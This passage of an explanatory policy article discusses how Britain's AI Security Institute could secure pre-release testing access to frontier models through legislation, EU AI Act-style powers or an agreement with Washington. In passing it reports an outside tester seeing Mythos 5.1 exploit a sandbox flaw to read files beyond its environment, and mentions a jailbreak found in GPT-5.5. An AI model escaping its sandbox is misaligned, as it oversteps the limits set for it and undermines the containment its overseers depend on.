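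A British law requiring companies to give AISI access would have helped most in a case like September's, when the White House made a request that American companies were legally free to decline. The companies could have told the White House that complying would break British law.

The law would be much weaker against a binding American order like the June export controls. A company can't obey conflicting orders from two governments, and American firms would probably follow the one that can shut down their main business. Britain could then ban the model from sale, but this would mostly hurt British users. A model available only to US organizations would be even harder for the law to reach. The law could partly solve this by covering all versions of a model if any of them is on sale in Britain. It could then apply to Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released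 for general use.

A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel goes further than the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for a regulator with this power. The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban anyone in Britain from developing superintelligent AI. Ministers would also have to keep watch over systems that might lead to it, and limit them. Few private members' bills become law without government support, and access for testers is a much narrower aim than a ban.

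### What the EU's powers add

The EU already has a law of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the EU AI Office. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can require access through a programming interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

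AISI has none of these powers, but they would not have restored the pre-release access it lost in September. The AI Act doesn't cover testing and development before a model goes on the market, and companies don't need the office's approval to launch. A British law modelled on the Act would have let a regulator demand access to Opus 5.5 from September 22 and examine it in much more depth than a customer can, but only once the public had the model. Britain would have to go further than the EU to guarantee testing before release.

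Rules can still encourage others to test models earlier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company uses outside evaluators as part of its framework for complying with the EU's code of practice and a California law on AI transparency. Mythos 5.1 therefore had outside testers even without AISI. One of them saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. But the company usually picks the testers under this arrangement, whereas the AI Office can choose its own.

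Forcing companies to give access may make them less open. An engineer can show AISI a half-finished safeguard and ask for help in breaking it, because AISI can't fine anyone. If the tester can impose a penalty, or works for the body that does, the company's lawyers will want to check what the engineer shares. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. That discourages lying, but it may also encourage companies to answer only the exact question. A cautious lawyer might hold back material like the unreleased configurations and internal security information that Anthropic gave government testers.

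The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how much they reduce companies' candor. To limit that loss, the Act lets the office hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before demanding access. Voluntary arrangements also have limits, as AISI found when it couldn't see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Britain could keep more of the existing trust by giving the legal power to a separate regulator, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in July. AISI would keep working with companies informally, and the regulator would step in only if a company refused.

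### An agreement with Washington

A standing agreement would address the immediate cause of the interruption, a decision by the American government. The two institutes agreed in 2024 to share access, but that didn't prevent the September request, which came from the White House rather than the US center. A new agreement would have to bind the offices that make such requests.

It could let both countries test at the same time, or limit the American head start to, say, five working days. In return, Britain could accept common security rules for handling unreleased models, with inspections by the other side. AISI's new controls on internet access and monitoring would be a good starting point for these rules. Each government could also promise to tell the other in writing when it asks a company to delay access, so that AISI would not learn of such requests from the press.

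The United States has less to gain, because most of the leading models are American and it can usually test them without British help. It still benefits from AISI's larger staff and budget, and from the flaws that AISI finds. However, a president could abandon an informal agreement as quickly as the White House reversed its request, while a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. Closer ties would also make it harder for AISI to present itself as independent of the rivalry between the United States and China.

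### Work that needs no early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on testing before release. They want it to help private firms evaluate AI and to work on one or more long-term research problems with ARIA, the British agency that funds ambitious research. These could include AI verification or what they call "agentic trust infrastructure", meaning ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. If an agent sent someone a malicious file, such a system might help the victim find out who was running the agent.

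They also see an economic case. The government has calculated that, with the right support, Britain's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from more than £1 billion now. That deserves some skepticism, because it is an official forecast for a favored industry and would require enormous growth. But this work by AISI is useful even if the forecast is wrong. Inspect, its studies of how scores rise with computing budget, and its comparisons of open-weight models have all helped other testers, and none of them depended mainly on unreleased models.

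None of this can replace a test before launch. When AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI was able to update its safeguards before the model went on sale. If AISI had found the same flaw a month later, anyone who discovered it first could already have used it. Research also doesn't help with a model that a company offers only to vetted customers, because AISI can't just buy an account.

The agreement with Washington should probably come first, since it deals with the interruption that happened and wouldn't require Parliament to design a new regulator. A narrow access law would take longer but would cover a company that decides for its own reasons to stop cooperating, which the agreement can't prevent. In the meantime, AISI can expand its other research, provided it keeps enough cyber and biology specialists to test a model at short notice.
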